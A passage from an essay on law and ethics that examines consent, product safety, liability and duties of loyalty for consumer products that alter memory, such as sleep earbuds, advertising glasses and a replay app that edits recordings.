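- The user may need an unaltered memory to judge whether to stop.
- The user cannot undo the effect by withdrawing consent or deleting data.

If all four are true, agreeing once before first use seems to authorise very little of what happens afterwards. But each is also true of some practices that most people accept.

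Patients can consent to a treatment without being certain of its results, as long as they know the likely risks and benefits. Kolber discusses propranolol, a blood-pressure drug that some experiments suggested could dull the emotional pain of a memory if taken within six hours of the event. Gilbert Meilaender, a member of the US President's Council on Bioethics, doubted that anyone could consent so soon, before knowing what part the memory would play in their life. Kolber replies that some women with a genetic risk of breast cancer have preventive mastectomies, although many of them would never have developed the disease. A badly shaken accident victim can also consent to an amputation.

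That reply works only if somebody knows the likely risks and benefits. The home studies of sounds played during sleep lasted a few nights, but a customer might wear earbuds for years. Unlike a patient, who knows which drug they are taking, a customer who accepts the earbuds' advertising cannot know whose products they will later remember better, because the advertisers can change.

Consent can be valid even if the person does not notice the effect. Sleeping pills act on people who are unconscious, and some have caused people to walk or even drive in their sleep and remember nothing the next day. Patients can still consent to them, partly because a doctor has warned them what to look out for and a partner may notice if something goes wrong. Advertising also affects people in ways they don't notice, and nobody asks for their consent first. But when an effect goes unnoticed, continued use is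 poor evidence of continued agreement. Someone who has spent six months wearing earbuds that alter memory or attention may not have noticed any change.

**Judging whether to stop.** The premise that a person can judge whether to stop is the most distinctive of the four. Suppose a woman knows that her replay app alters recordings, and the app makes her former husband sound kinder in old arguments. She comes to remember the marriage as happier than it was. She can delete the app at any time, but it has changed the memories that would give her a reason to. Vermont's original bill addressed a similar problem by voiding consent obtained through a bypass, but it would not have covered this app.

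In the 1980s and 1990s, some psychotherapists used hypnosis and guided imagery to recover supposedly repressed memories of childhood abuse. The patients had consented to therapy, but some came to remember abuse that had never happened. Because the memories felt real, they seemed to confirm that the therapy was working. Some patients later sued for malpractice, and courts became wary of recovered memories as evidence.

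Hypnosis and psychotherapy rightly remain lawful. The episode suggests that a person whose memory may change needs someone else's judgment to protect them, as well as their own consent. Therapists can provide that judgment, and they have professional standards and can lose their licences. The user of a replay app may have nobody in that role.

The premise matters less in the other two cases. People who remember a brand of crisps better can still decide whether they want earbuds that play advertisements. The premise would matter if the maker also used the sounds to strengthen pleasant memories of the earbuds.

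People can consent to surgery, which is often irreversible, so the permanence of a change to memory cannot by itself make consent invalid. Data protection law also accepts that withdrawing consent has limits, since under the GDPR text in Algolia's *CHAPTER II Principles* it does not make earlier processing unlawful. Hunton notes that people in Colorado can have their neural data deleted, but deletion does not reverse a change to memory. Permanence is still a good reason to require a fuller explanation before someone consents.

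Consent to a change in memory still has some value given all four premises, but it is unreliable when someone agrees once to open-ended changes and cannot check them later. The disclosed replay app fits this description well, and the disclosed earbuds fit it partly. The disclosed glasses hardly fit it, because the wearer is awake, can see the highlights and can take the glasses off.

### People who want their memories changed

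Kolber quotes two people who reacted differently to the idea of dulling traumatic memories, and a law that made the same choice for everyone would be wrong for one of them. A mother who had watched her two teenage sons die after a car crash wanted to keep every detail, both for the trial and for her own well-being. Someone with severe post-traumatic stress disorder would have sold their soul "to the devil himself" to be rid of flashbacks and night terrors.

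Kolber concludes that people should have a "freedom of memory", a bundle of rights over what happens to their own memories. It might include rights to weaken memories, strengthen them and keep them private, as well as protection against forced changes and the secret implantation of false memories. It would support a man who asks for help in softening his memory of a crash, and it would count against the undisclosed replay app. But it was only a proposal. Kolber searched the legal database Westlaw in 2006 and found no court opinion that contained the phrase "freedom of memory".

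According to Lavazza's *Erasing traumatic memories* (2015), Bublitz and the legal scholar Reinhard Merkel want the law to protect people's minds from others and to leave people free to alter their own minds, even with drugs that erase memories.

Lavazza objects that individually reasonable choices can together cause harm. One example is a pill that erases memories of abuse, in a society where most women suffer violence at home. Each woman would have a good reason to take it, but fewer would then protest, and the violence might get worse, even for those who had taken it. Similarly, if crime victims routinely chose to forget, more criminals would go free and everyone would be less safe.

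Lavazza accepts that only extreme scenarios would justify restricting individual choice on these grounds, and that removing one unpleasant memory is not one of them. No consumer product comes close to erasing memories on this scale. The objection is still a reason to think differently about an app with millions of users than about one patient's treatment.

Kolber also accepts limits. In 1892, a Maine court held that deliberately getting a witness drunk to prevent testimony was obstruction of justice, and Kolber thinks using a memory drug could be too. Kolber opposes broad restrictions but is open to narrow ones, such as requiring a prescription.

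The argument from altered memory still applies to the man who wants a softer memory of his crash. He cannot foresee the exact result or reverse it, and he might later misjudge how dangerous his driving had been. The President's Council similarly worried that someone who witnesses a murder and takes a drug to dull the memory could come to think that the murder "wasn't so terrible". But the man chose which memory to change and how, and the change serves his own purposes.

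The disclosed replay app requires far more trust. Its user knows only that the replay differs from the recording and may change the memory, and the company decides what to alter. Accepting the risk of some unspecified change seems to me much less than consenting to a particular one, as the man did, and a law could reasonably treat only his agreement as full consent.

Philosophers disagree about whether softening a painful memory is good for the person. *Memory-Modulation* (Lavazza, 2018) finds the choice ethically problematic under some theories of the self and personal identity. A consumer-protection agency is badly placed to choose between these theories, which is a reason to let people decide for themselves whether to soften their own memories.

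Guevara and Muñoz (2026) argue in *Disembodied neurorights?* that therapeutic and non-therapeutic changes to memory need different standards of consent, because an expected medical benefit can justify more risk. On this view, a company that alters replays for entertainment should meet a stricter standard than a therapist treating trauma. Current law does roughly the reverse, because it requires informed consent for the therapy but generally not for the entertainment.

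Consent is especially difficult when a change works best if the person believes it. Researchers have planted false memories about food, such as having loved asparagus or got sick from strawberry ice cream, to see whether this could lead to healthier eating. *Public Attitudes on the Ethics of Deceptively Planting False Memories* quotes one writer who wants psychotherapy to explore implanting "good" memories under strict control, and another who thinks it violates people's dignity and autonomy even if it makes them healthier. A patient could agree in advance to be misled about an unspecified food, since describing the false memory in the consent form might well defeat the purpose. However, labelled photographs still distorted people's memories in the experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues.

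### Stronger forms of consent, and bans

Lawmakers could add several safeguards to a single agreement before first use. The table shows how far each would address the four problems.

| Safeguard | Cannot foresee the effect | May not notice it | Altered memory affects the decision to stop | Cannot undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent for each function | Partly | No | No | No |
| Repeated consent | Partly | Partly | No, without something to compare | No |
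| Waiting period before first use | Partly | No | No | No, but fewer hasty choices |
| Unaltered copy of recordings | No | Yes, if the user checks | Partly | Partly |
| Ban that consent cannot lift | Avoids the problem | Avoids the problem | Avoids the problem | Avoids the problem |

**Consent for each function.** Colorado's rules on separate purposes are a useful model. The earbud maker would ask about sleep sounds and advertisers' sounds separately, and a customer could accept one and refuse the other. To cover changes to memory, each request would have to describe the effect on the person as well as the use of data. The main risk is that people stop reading the requests. Minnesota's bill would have required new forms each time someone connected to a device, which shows how quickly this approach can become impractical.

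**Repeated consent.** Under the Code of Colorado Regulations' *Refreshing Consent* (2023), a company that processes sensitive data must ask for consent again if the customer has not interacted with it for 24 months, unless the customer can change their preferences at any time. It also needs new consent if its purpose changes materially into a secondary use. The 24-month rule works well for forgotten accounts but badly for products that affect memory, because someone who wears the earbuds every night is the most exposed and would never trigger it. A better rule would require the company to ask again after a certain amount of use, or whenever a new advertiser joined.

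Asking for consent again does little for the woman whose app has improved her marriage, because she would base her answer on her altered memories. She could decide better if she first saw an original recording or a note she had written before using the app.

**Cooling-off periods.** EU law gives consumers 14 days to cancel most online purchases. For a memory product, that period comes too late, because the user may have formed a false memory by the third day and a refund will not remove it. A waiting period between the explanation and the first altered replay would make more sense. Delay can be harmful in medicine, as the six-hour limit on propranolol shows, but old recordings do not expire, so a grieving person would lose little by waiting a week or two.

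**An unaltered copy.** Kolber accepts that society may sometimes have to preserve the information in a memory before letting someone weaken it. The replay app could easily do this by keeping the original recording, so that the user or a court could check what happened. The copy would restore knowledge of the event but might not restore the memory, and none of the experiments described earlier tested whether seeing the original again removes a false memory. Someone trying to get over a trauma may not want the original within easy reach, but a relative or therapist could keep it for them. The safeguard would not work for the earbuds or glasses, which have no original to preserve.

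The Digital Services Act already bans platforms from showing advertising based on profiling that uses special categories of personal data, even if the user consents. Such a ban overrides people's choices, so it needs a better reason than the difficulty of obtaining consent. It is easiest to defend when users gain almost nothing from the prohibited practice. Playing advertisers' sounds through sleep earbuds fits that description, because the earbuds could improve sleep just as well without them. If the practice were banned, customers might lose a discount, but they would still be free to strengthen memories they had chosen themselves.

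The same reasoning does not support a ban on altered replays, because some people have good reasons to want them. Requiring specific consent, a short wait and a copy of the original for these replays would respect Kolber's freedom of memory and still answer much of the argument against relying on consent. These requirements would also be stricter than anything in the unfairness test, under which the FTC asks whether customers could reasonably have avoided an injury.

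### Children and bystanders

Colorado classifies all personal data from a known child as sensitive, so a company needs consent to process it even if the data has nothing to do with the brain. Under the GDPR, an online service that relies on consent must get it from a parent if the child is under 16, though member states may lower that age to as little as 13. These rules let parents decide about a child's data, but they do not settle whether a parent may agree to a change in what the child remembers.

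Parents can consent to a child's medical treatment because it is supposed to serve the child's interests. A separated parent who used a replay app to make the other parent seem colder at past birthday parties would be serving their own interests. This risk is plausible, since some children formed false memories in the virtual-reality experiment that Bonnail and colleagues cite. The case for banning altered replays outside therapy is much stronger for young children than for adults.

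Other people in a recording may not have agreed to anything. If an app alters a recording so that a brother sounds crueller than he was, his sister's consent covers changes to her own memory at most, and he may never learn why she has stopped calling. The GDPR gives him some rights over a recording of himself, including a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but he has no comparable right over what she remembers.

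## What designers and manufacturers owe users

Product-safety and liability rules put duties on whoever makes a product, and most of those duties apply whatever the buyer has agreed to. For example, a company cannot sell a kettle that gives electric shocks even if its customers have signed a consent form. These rules are therefore promising where consent is unreliable, as it is for the replay app, and some also protect people who never bought the product. But legislators wrote them to address physical injuries such as burns and broken bones, so they only partly cover changes to memory.

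### Wellness products and medical devices in the United States

Medical devices face the strictest product rules. Earbuds that deepen sleep arguably count as devices under American law, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) leaves many such products alone. *General Wellness* (2026), the FDA's non-binding guidance of January 6, states that the agency does not intend to examine low-risk products that their makers intend only for general wellness. Makers can sell these products without FDA clearance and without reporting injuries to the agency.

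Under the FDA's wellness policy, claims about sleep, relaxation, concentration, decision-making and learning capacity count as wellness claims as long as they mention no disease. A product is too risky for the policy if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses technology, such as lasers, that could hurt people without specific controls. The FDA gives a neurostimulation device sold to improve memory as one example. The agency cites the danger of the electricity and raises no concern about the change in memory. Software that plays relaxing music does not count as a device.

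A headband that improves memory with an electric current therefore does not qualify for the policy, while earbuds that use sound for the same purpose probably do. This distinction makes sense for physical safety, but it means the FDA would not check whether a device makes its users remember one company's products better than another's.

The earbuds in the test case arguably fall outside the policy, which applies only if all of a product's intended uses are wellness uses. The advertisers' sounds are meant to help customers remember a brand of crisps, which is not a wellness use. Read literally, the policy would therefore not cover the earbuds, and the FDA would have to decide whether they are a device. However, the agency usually judges intended use largely by how a company markets its product, and the maker that doesn't disclose the sounds markets its earbuds for sleep.

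The glasses and the replay app are not health products, so medical device law does not apply to them. If the app's developer claimed that it treats post-traumatic stress disorder, the app would probably become a medical device. If the developer then dropped the claim, the app would no longer be a medical device, even though its effect on memory would be the same.

The January guidance replaced the 2019 version. Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026) explains that the definition of a wellness product stayed the same but that companies got more leeway on which products qualify. The FDA warns that qualifying does not show that a product is safe or works.

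The policy may also leave some products without an active safety regulator. The Consumer Product Safety Commission oversees ordinary goods, but by law it generally has no authority over medical devices. Earbuds could meet the legal definition of a device, which would exclude them from the commission's oversight, while the FDA declines to examine them. The FDA says it may consult the commission about which agency is responsible for a product.

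### Non-medical brain stimulation in the EU

The EU's Medical Devices Regulation also covers a short list of products that have no medical purpose but carry similar risks, such as coloured contact lenses. The list includes brain-stimulation equipment, which the regulation describes as applying "electrical currents or magnetic or electromagnetic fields that penetrate the cranium" to modify brain activity (quoted by the European Ombudsman). The European Commission (2022) moved this equipment into class III, the highest risk class. Some neuroscientists consider that classification a mistake.

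An independent body must assess such a headband before a company can sell it for wellness. The EU's common specifications also require the manufacturer to analyse psychological risks and long-term cognitive side effects. No other rule on consumer products comes as close to requiring manufacturers to find out what a device does to its user's mind.

Sound is not on the list. According to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2023), the regulation covers a non-medical product only if it is on the list and within the scope of the common specifications. The glasses emit light, which is electromagnetic, but it enters the eye and does not penetrate the skull.

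| Product | FDA wellness policy | EU rules on non-medical brain stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Headband that applies a current to improve memory | Does not qualify | Covered, class III |
| Earbuds that play sounds during sleep | Probably qualify, and the FDA leaves them alone | Not covered |
| Glasses that highlight products | Not a health product | Not covered |
| Replay app | Not a health product, unless the developer makes medical claims | Not covered |

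Medical-device law thus covers the headband that applies a weak current, which the Minnesota and Vermont bills would not have covered, but it covers none of the three test cases. The headband warrants some extra caution because a current through the skull can burn skin. But the duty to study cognitive side effects has little to do with burns, and it would make just as much sense for earbuds worn every night.

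### Product safety and liability in the EU

Products not covered by more specific EU safety rules fall under the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 13, 2024. Companies may sell consumers only safe products. They must analyse the risks before sale, keep the documents for ten years and report accidents. Authorities can order a recall. The risk assessment must consider whether a product can learn or change. The regulation's recitals mention risks to mental health from connected products, especially for children.

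The regulation could plausibly apply to earbuds that woke people every night. A false memory is a health risk only if it is likely to make someone ill. It is less certain that the regulation covers an app sold without hardware.

Safety rules aim to prevent injuries, and liability rules compensate people for them. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that companies place on the market after December 8, 2026. (The original text had December 9, and the EU corrected it in May.) A 1985 directive continues to cover products placed on the market earlier. The company Nothing plans to give details of its AI notetaking earbuds on December 8, so pairs that reach European shops after that day will fall under the new rules.

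An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the company was careless. According to the recitals in the text from the Council of the European Union (2024), this liability without fault should apply to software as well as physical goods. A free app is also covered if a company supplies it commercially, although its price may matter under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.

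Suppose a free replay app secretly alters recordings of old birthday parties so that a woman's brother sounds crueller. She stops speaking to him, and a year later one of them develops depression. The directive compensates anyone injured by a defective product, so whichever sibling became ill could claim. This improves on data protection law, which gave the brother rights only over the recording.

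The success of either claim would depend mostly on the type of damage. The directive covers personal injury, "including medically recognised damage to psychological health", and the recitals describe harm that a doctor has certified and that could require therapy. Diagnosed depression would qualify, but a false memory or a broken relationship alone would not.

The directive also covers the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes. If the app overwrote the only copy of a family video, the user could claim compensation. But EU law defines data as a digital representation of facts or information, so she could not claim for the same damage to her own memory of the event.

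A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts consider how the company presented it, its foreseeable uses, and the needs of the group it is meant for. Users can clearly expect an app's replay to be accurate, but a company could argue that accuracy concerns quality, not safety. The argument would be weaker if the company sold the app to people with dementia.

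The company could also argue that the altered video is information rather than a product. The recitals exclude the content of digital files, such as media files, from product liability. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed wrong health advice. The sister would answer that the defect is in the software, which altered her recording and hid the change.

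Several rules help people who cannot see what a product did to them:

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if it fails to do so.
- If scientific or technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant shows to be likely.
- The three-year deadline starts only when the person knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible.

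The company can rebut these presumptions, for example by showing that the depression had another cause. A separate final deadline, normally ten years, also applies.

A company is ordinarily not liable for a defect that arose after it put the product on the market, but it loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a connected service that it still controls. If an update in 2028 gave a harmless replay app the ability to alter people's voices, the developer would be liable for the resulting injuries. The developer could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That argument would be hard to sustain for false memories, given the experiments on edited photographs. An earbud maker could make it more easily if its sounds caused harm only after years of use, because the home studies lasted a few nights.

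### Design defects and failure to warn

American product liability is mostly judge-made state law. In many states, a product has a design defect if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A maker is also liable for failing to give a reasonable warning that would have reduced the risk. A warning does not always excuse a bad design, so a design-defect claim could survive in the disclosed replay case, where deception claims usually fail.

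In an alternative design, the app could keep the original recording and mark what it has changed. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula, under which a company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. Storing a second copy of a video costs a few cents, so even a small chance that someone falls out with their family over an altered version would justify the expense.

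However, courts have been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the book's content was not a product. Plaintiffs are in a better position when they object to the design of software. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the same court allowed a negligence claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive too fast. That filter is fairly similar to glasses that add something to the wearer's view.

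The larger obstacle is the injury, because most states restrict claims for emotional harm without physical harm. In an exception involving memory, a jury in Napa, California, awarded Gary Ramona $500,000 in 1994 against therapists who had reinforced his daughter's supposed memories that he had abused her. He had not been their patient, and his claim resembles the one the brother might bring. But a therapist takes on responsibility for a patient's mind, and no court seems to have imposed a similar duty on an app developer.

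### The litigation over addictive design

The closest recent precedent for a claim about effects on the mind is the litigation over social media, in which plaintiffs blame features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive use. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict. Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

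The second trial in the same court ended without a verdict because every company settled with the two teenagers who had sued, blamed the platforms for their depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Snap settled last, on November 2, after jury selection had begun (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). In August, Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state and territory and promised to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. Settlements pay plaintiffs and can change products, but they do not establish what the law requires, so the precedent consists mainly of one jury's verdict.

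In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a $25 billion penalty, which Meta plans to appeal. Claims Journal reports that the jury had found that the company misled users about privacy and hate speech. The case is a precedent for deception claims but not for liability over design.

Meta's main defence is Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what others post. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta argues that the woman was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms. In August a federal appeals court let about 2,400 other suits proceed without ruling on that defence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* explains that the court held Section 230 can be a defence to liability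 but does not make a company immune from being sued, so Meta had appealed too early.

Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions about other people's content as "product design defects", and that experts dispute the science of social media addiction. The objection about content has some force for the earbuds, because advertisers supply the sounds, but very little for the replay app, because its own software creates the alteration.

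The scientific objection applies differently to memory. Randomised experiments provide strong evidence that altered pictures cause false memories, but researchers have not shown that these memories make people ill. The young people suing Meta describe illnesses and years of heavy use that began in childhood. Someone who misremembers a holiday has a much weaker case, and a lawyer working for a share of the damages would probably decline it.

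### A duty of loyalty

Liability law concerns what a product did to someone. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in 2016 that some companies should have duties because of their relationship with their users. The law requires fiduciaries, such as doctors and lawyers, to act in the interests of people who depend on them. Balkin argues that online companies are in a similar position because they invite users' trust and know a great deal about them, while users cannot check what the companies do. As "information fiduciaries", these companies would owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though weaker ones than a doctor owes a patient.

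Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, illustrated the idea with a map app that sends a driver past a pancake restaurant because the restaurant has paid for it. The glasses do something similar when they brighten a sponsor's cereal. A duty of loyalty would forbid this without requiring proof that the wearer remembered anything or lost money. It would also suit the replay case, where there may be no purchase or diagnosable injury. Disclosure would protect companies less, because a fiduciary normally needs informed consent to a conflict of interest, and a notice may not be enough.

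Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, published the best-known criticism in 2019. They made several objections:

- Company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests conflict with those of users.
- Companies that live on targeted advertising profit from holding people's attention and influencing what they buy. A serious duty of loyalty would destroy that business, and a mild one would change little.
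- The comparison with doctors fails. Khan and Pozen ask readers to imagine a doctor who treats patients for free and earns a living by helping marketers sell to them.
- The proposal could distract legislators from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies.

Balkin replied in 2020 that directors have to obey the law even when it reduces profits, so a statute could put users' interests first. He also regards fiduciary duties as a supplement to competition law, not a substitute for it. The American privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have answered the complaint about vagueness by proposing specific rules that prohibit designs that work against the people who trust a company.

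The reply about directors seems right to me, but the objection about business models is harder to dismiss. How strong it is depends on how a company earns its money. NextSense charges about $300 for its earbuds and could refuse advertisers' money without ruining its business. A free replay app funded by sponsors could not, and a duty of loyalty would probably force it to charge its users. That may be acceptable for a product that can change what people remember.

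A duty of loyalty would not settle every case. A company whose app makes a user's dead father sound kinder than he was might be serving her loyally or misleading her badly, depending on what she wants and how the app affects her later. The Data Care Act, first introduced in the US Senate in 2018, would create a general duty of this kind, but Congress has not passed it.

### What UNESCO and technical standards ask for

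UNESCO's non-binding Recommendation on neurotechnology sets out duties for developers as well as rights for users. According to Inside Privacy, everyone involved in a product, from its design to its disposal, should be open about what they do and try to anticipate harm, and uses should be based on scientific evidence. In healthcare, governments should strengthen systems for reporting adverse effects. The national commissions' brochure adds that governments should encourage manufacturers to adopt a code of ethics "by design" and make privacy-preserving technology the default. In an interview with UN News (2025), UNESCO official Dafna Feinholz also called for transparency and redress.

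These are reasonable aims, but a regulator could not easily prove that a company had failed to "anticipate harm". Technical standards are more precise about procedure. IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, describes how a design team can identify users' values and turn them into product requirements. Another standard, C2PA, lets software attach a signed record of edits to a photograph or video. Neither standard limits how much a product may affect memory.

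A related legal duty comes from the AI Act's transparency rules, which began to apply in August 2026, with extra time for some existing systems. Companies whose AI generates or manipulates images, sound or video must mark the output so that software can detect it, with an exception for AI that assists with standard editing. An AI replay app that invents an insult would probably have to add such a mark, but the person in the headset would not see it if only software can read it. A separate rule requires whoever uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose it, but people acting privately are exempt, so a developer might argue that its customer made the video.

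### Duties that outsiders can test

The aims behind these texts could become duties that someone outside the company can check. The four duties below are proposals, and no law currently imposes all of them.

| Duty | What the company would do | How an outsider could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Compare what people remember with and without the feature, before release and a month later | Repeat the comparison using the published method |
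| Log | Record each alteration, highlight or memory sound, and the reason for it | Compare the log with the original recording or with what the device did |
| Label | Mark the altered part while the user is looking at it | Ask viewers afterwards which parts were altered |
| Separate | Keep sponsors from influencing what the product strengthens, highlights or alters | Swap the list of sponsors and see whether the output changes |

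Even a fairly small company can measure how its product affects memory. By a standard calculation, it would need about 800 people per group, each making one choice, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the nap experiment by Ai and colleagues (about seven percentage points). Recruiting that many people is hard for a university laboratory but feasible for a company with 50,000 customers. The company would have to tell participants that they were in an experiment, which Facebook did not do when it altered users' news feeds. A month-long test would miss harms that take years to appear, so the company would also need a way for customers to report problems.

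**Logging** matters because a court applying the Product Liability Directive can order a developer to disclose only the evidence it has, and a developer that never recorded its alterations would have nothing to disclose. The log would describe people's private recordings, so it is probably safest on the user's own device.

Labels need to be tested for whether people understand them, because even a prominent label can fail. In the experiment on AI-edited photographs, people formed false memories despite seeing a label. A regulator could require that most viewers be able to identify the altered parts straight after a replay and again a week later. Nobody knows yet whether any label could pass such a test. If none can, that would be a good reason to restrict the feature instead.

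Separating sponsors from memory functions is the simplest duty to enforce because it doesn't require measuring anyone's mind. A tester could show the glasses the same supermarket shelf twice, with different sponsors in the system. If a different cereal box lights up, the company has broken the rule. The duty would also apply to the disclosed versions of the earbuds and glasses, which most existing law permits. In the United States, a ban on truthful paid highlights would face the same free-speech objections as other limits on advertising.

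These duties would have drawbacks. A small developer might spend more on a memory study than on the feature itself, and a grieving user would find an app less comforting if it constantly marked its own alterations. Without a limit, the duty to measure would also require a trial for every photo album and calendar. A sensible law would therefore apply that duty only to features that the company designs to affect memory or has good reason to think will affect it.

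### Who is responsible for an altered replay

Three of the four duties would have changed what happened to the brother and sister. A study before release would have shown that users came to remember invented insults. The log would have recorded that the software altered his voice on a particular evening, and a label would have given her a reason to doubt the scene while she watched it. The fourth, the separation of sponsors, would have made no difference because nobody had paid for the change.

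The app developer chose the alteration and hid it, so the developer bears most of the responsibility. It is also the only company that could have measured the effect, and under the Product Liability Directive it is the manufacturer of the software.

The headset maker's responsibility depends on its control over the app. If the maker built the replay function into the headset, or had another company supply it, the maker and the developer are both liable, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. If the user downloaded the app from an independent developer, the maker is probably not liable merely because the headset can run it. The maker could still have a duty to provide what every app needs, such as a protected area of the display for labels that developers cannot cover. A maker that runs its own app store could also refuse apps that keep no log.

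The replay case has no advertiser, but suppose a hotel chain paid the developer to make old holidays look sunnier. The Product Liability Directive's list of companies that can be liable includes manufacturers, importers and distributors, but not companies that only buy advertising. Consumer law is the better route, since the chain would be promoting its hotels without disclosing it. The chain should also share responsibility for the harm if it chose the memory or paid according to how well people remembered the hotel, because it would then have bought the change in memory and not just advertising space.

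That rule matters more in the earbud case, because advertisers do choose which memories the sounds strengthen. The maker could not shift all the blame to them, since it built the system and decided to sell access to it. Under the directive, a company cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person, nor can it reduce that liability because a third party also contributed to the damage. An earbud maker that had to compensate a customer could still try to recover the money from the advertiser under contract law.
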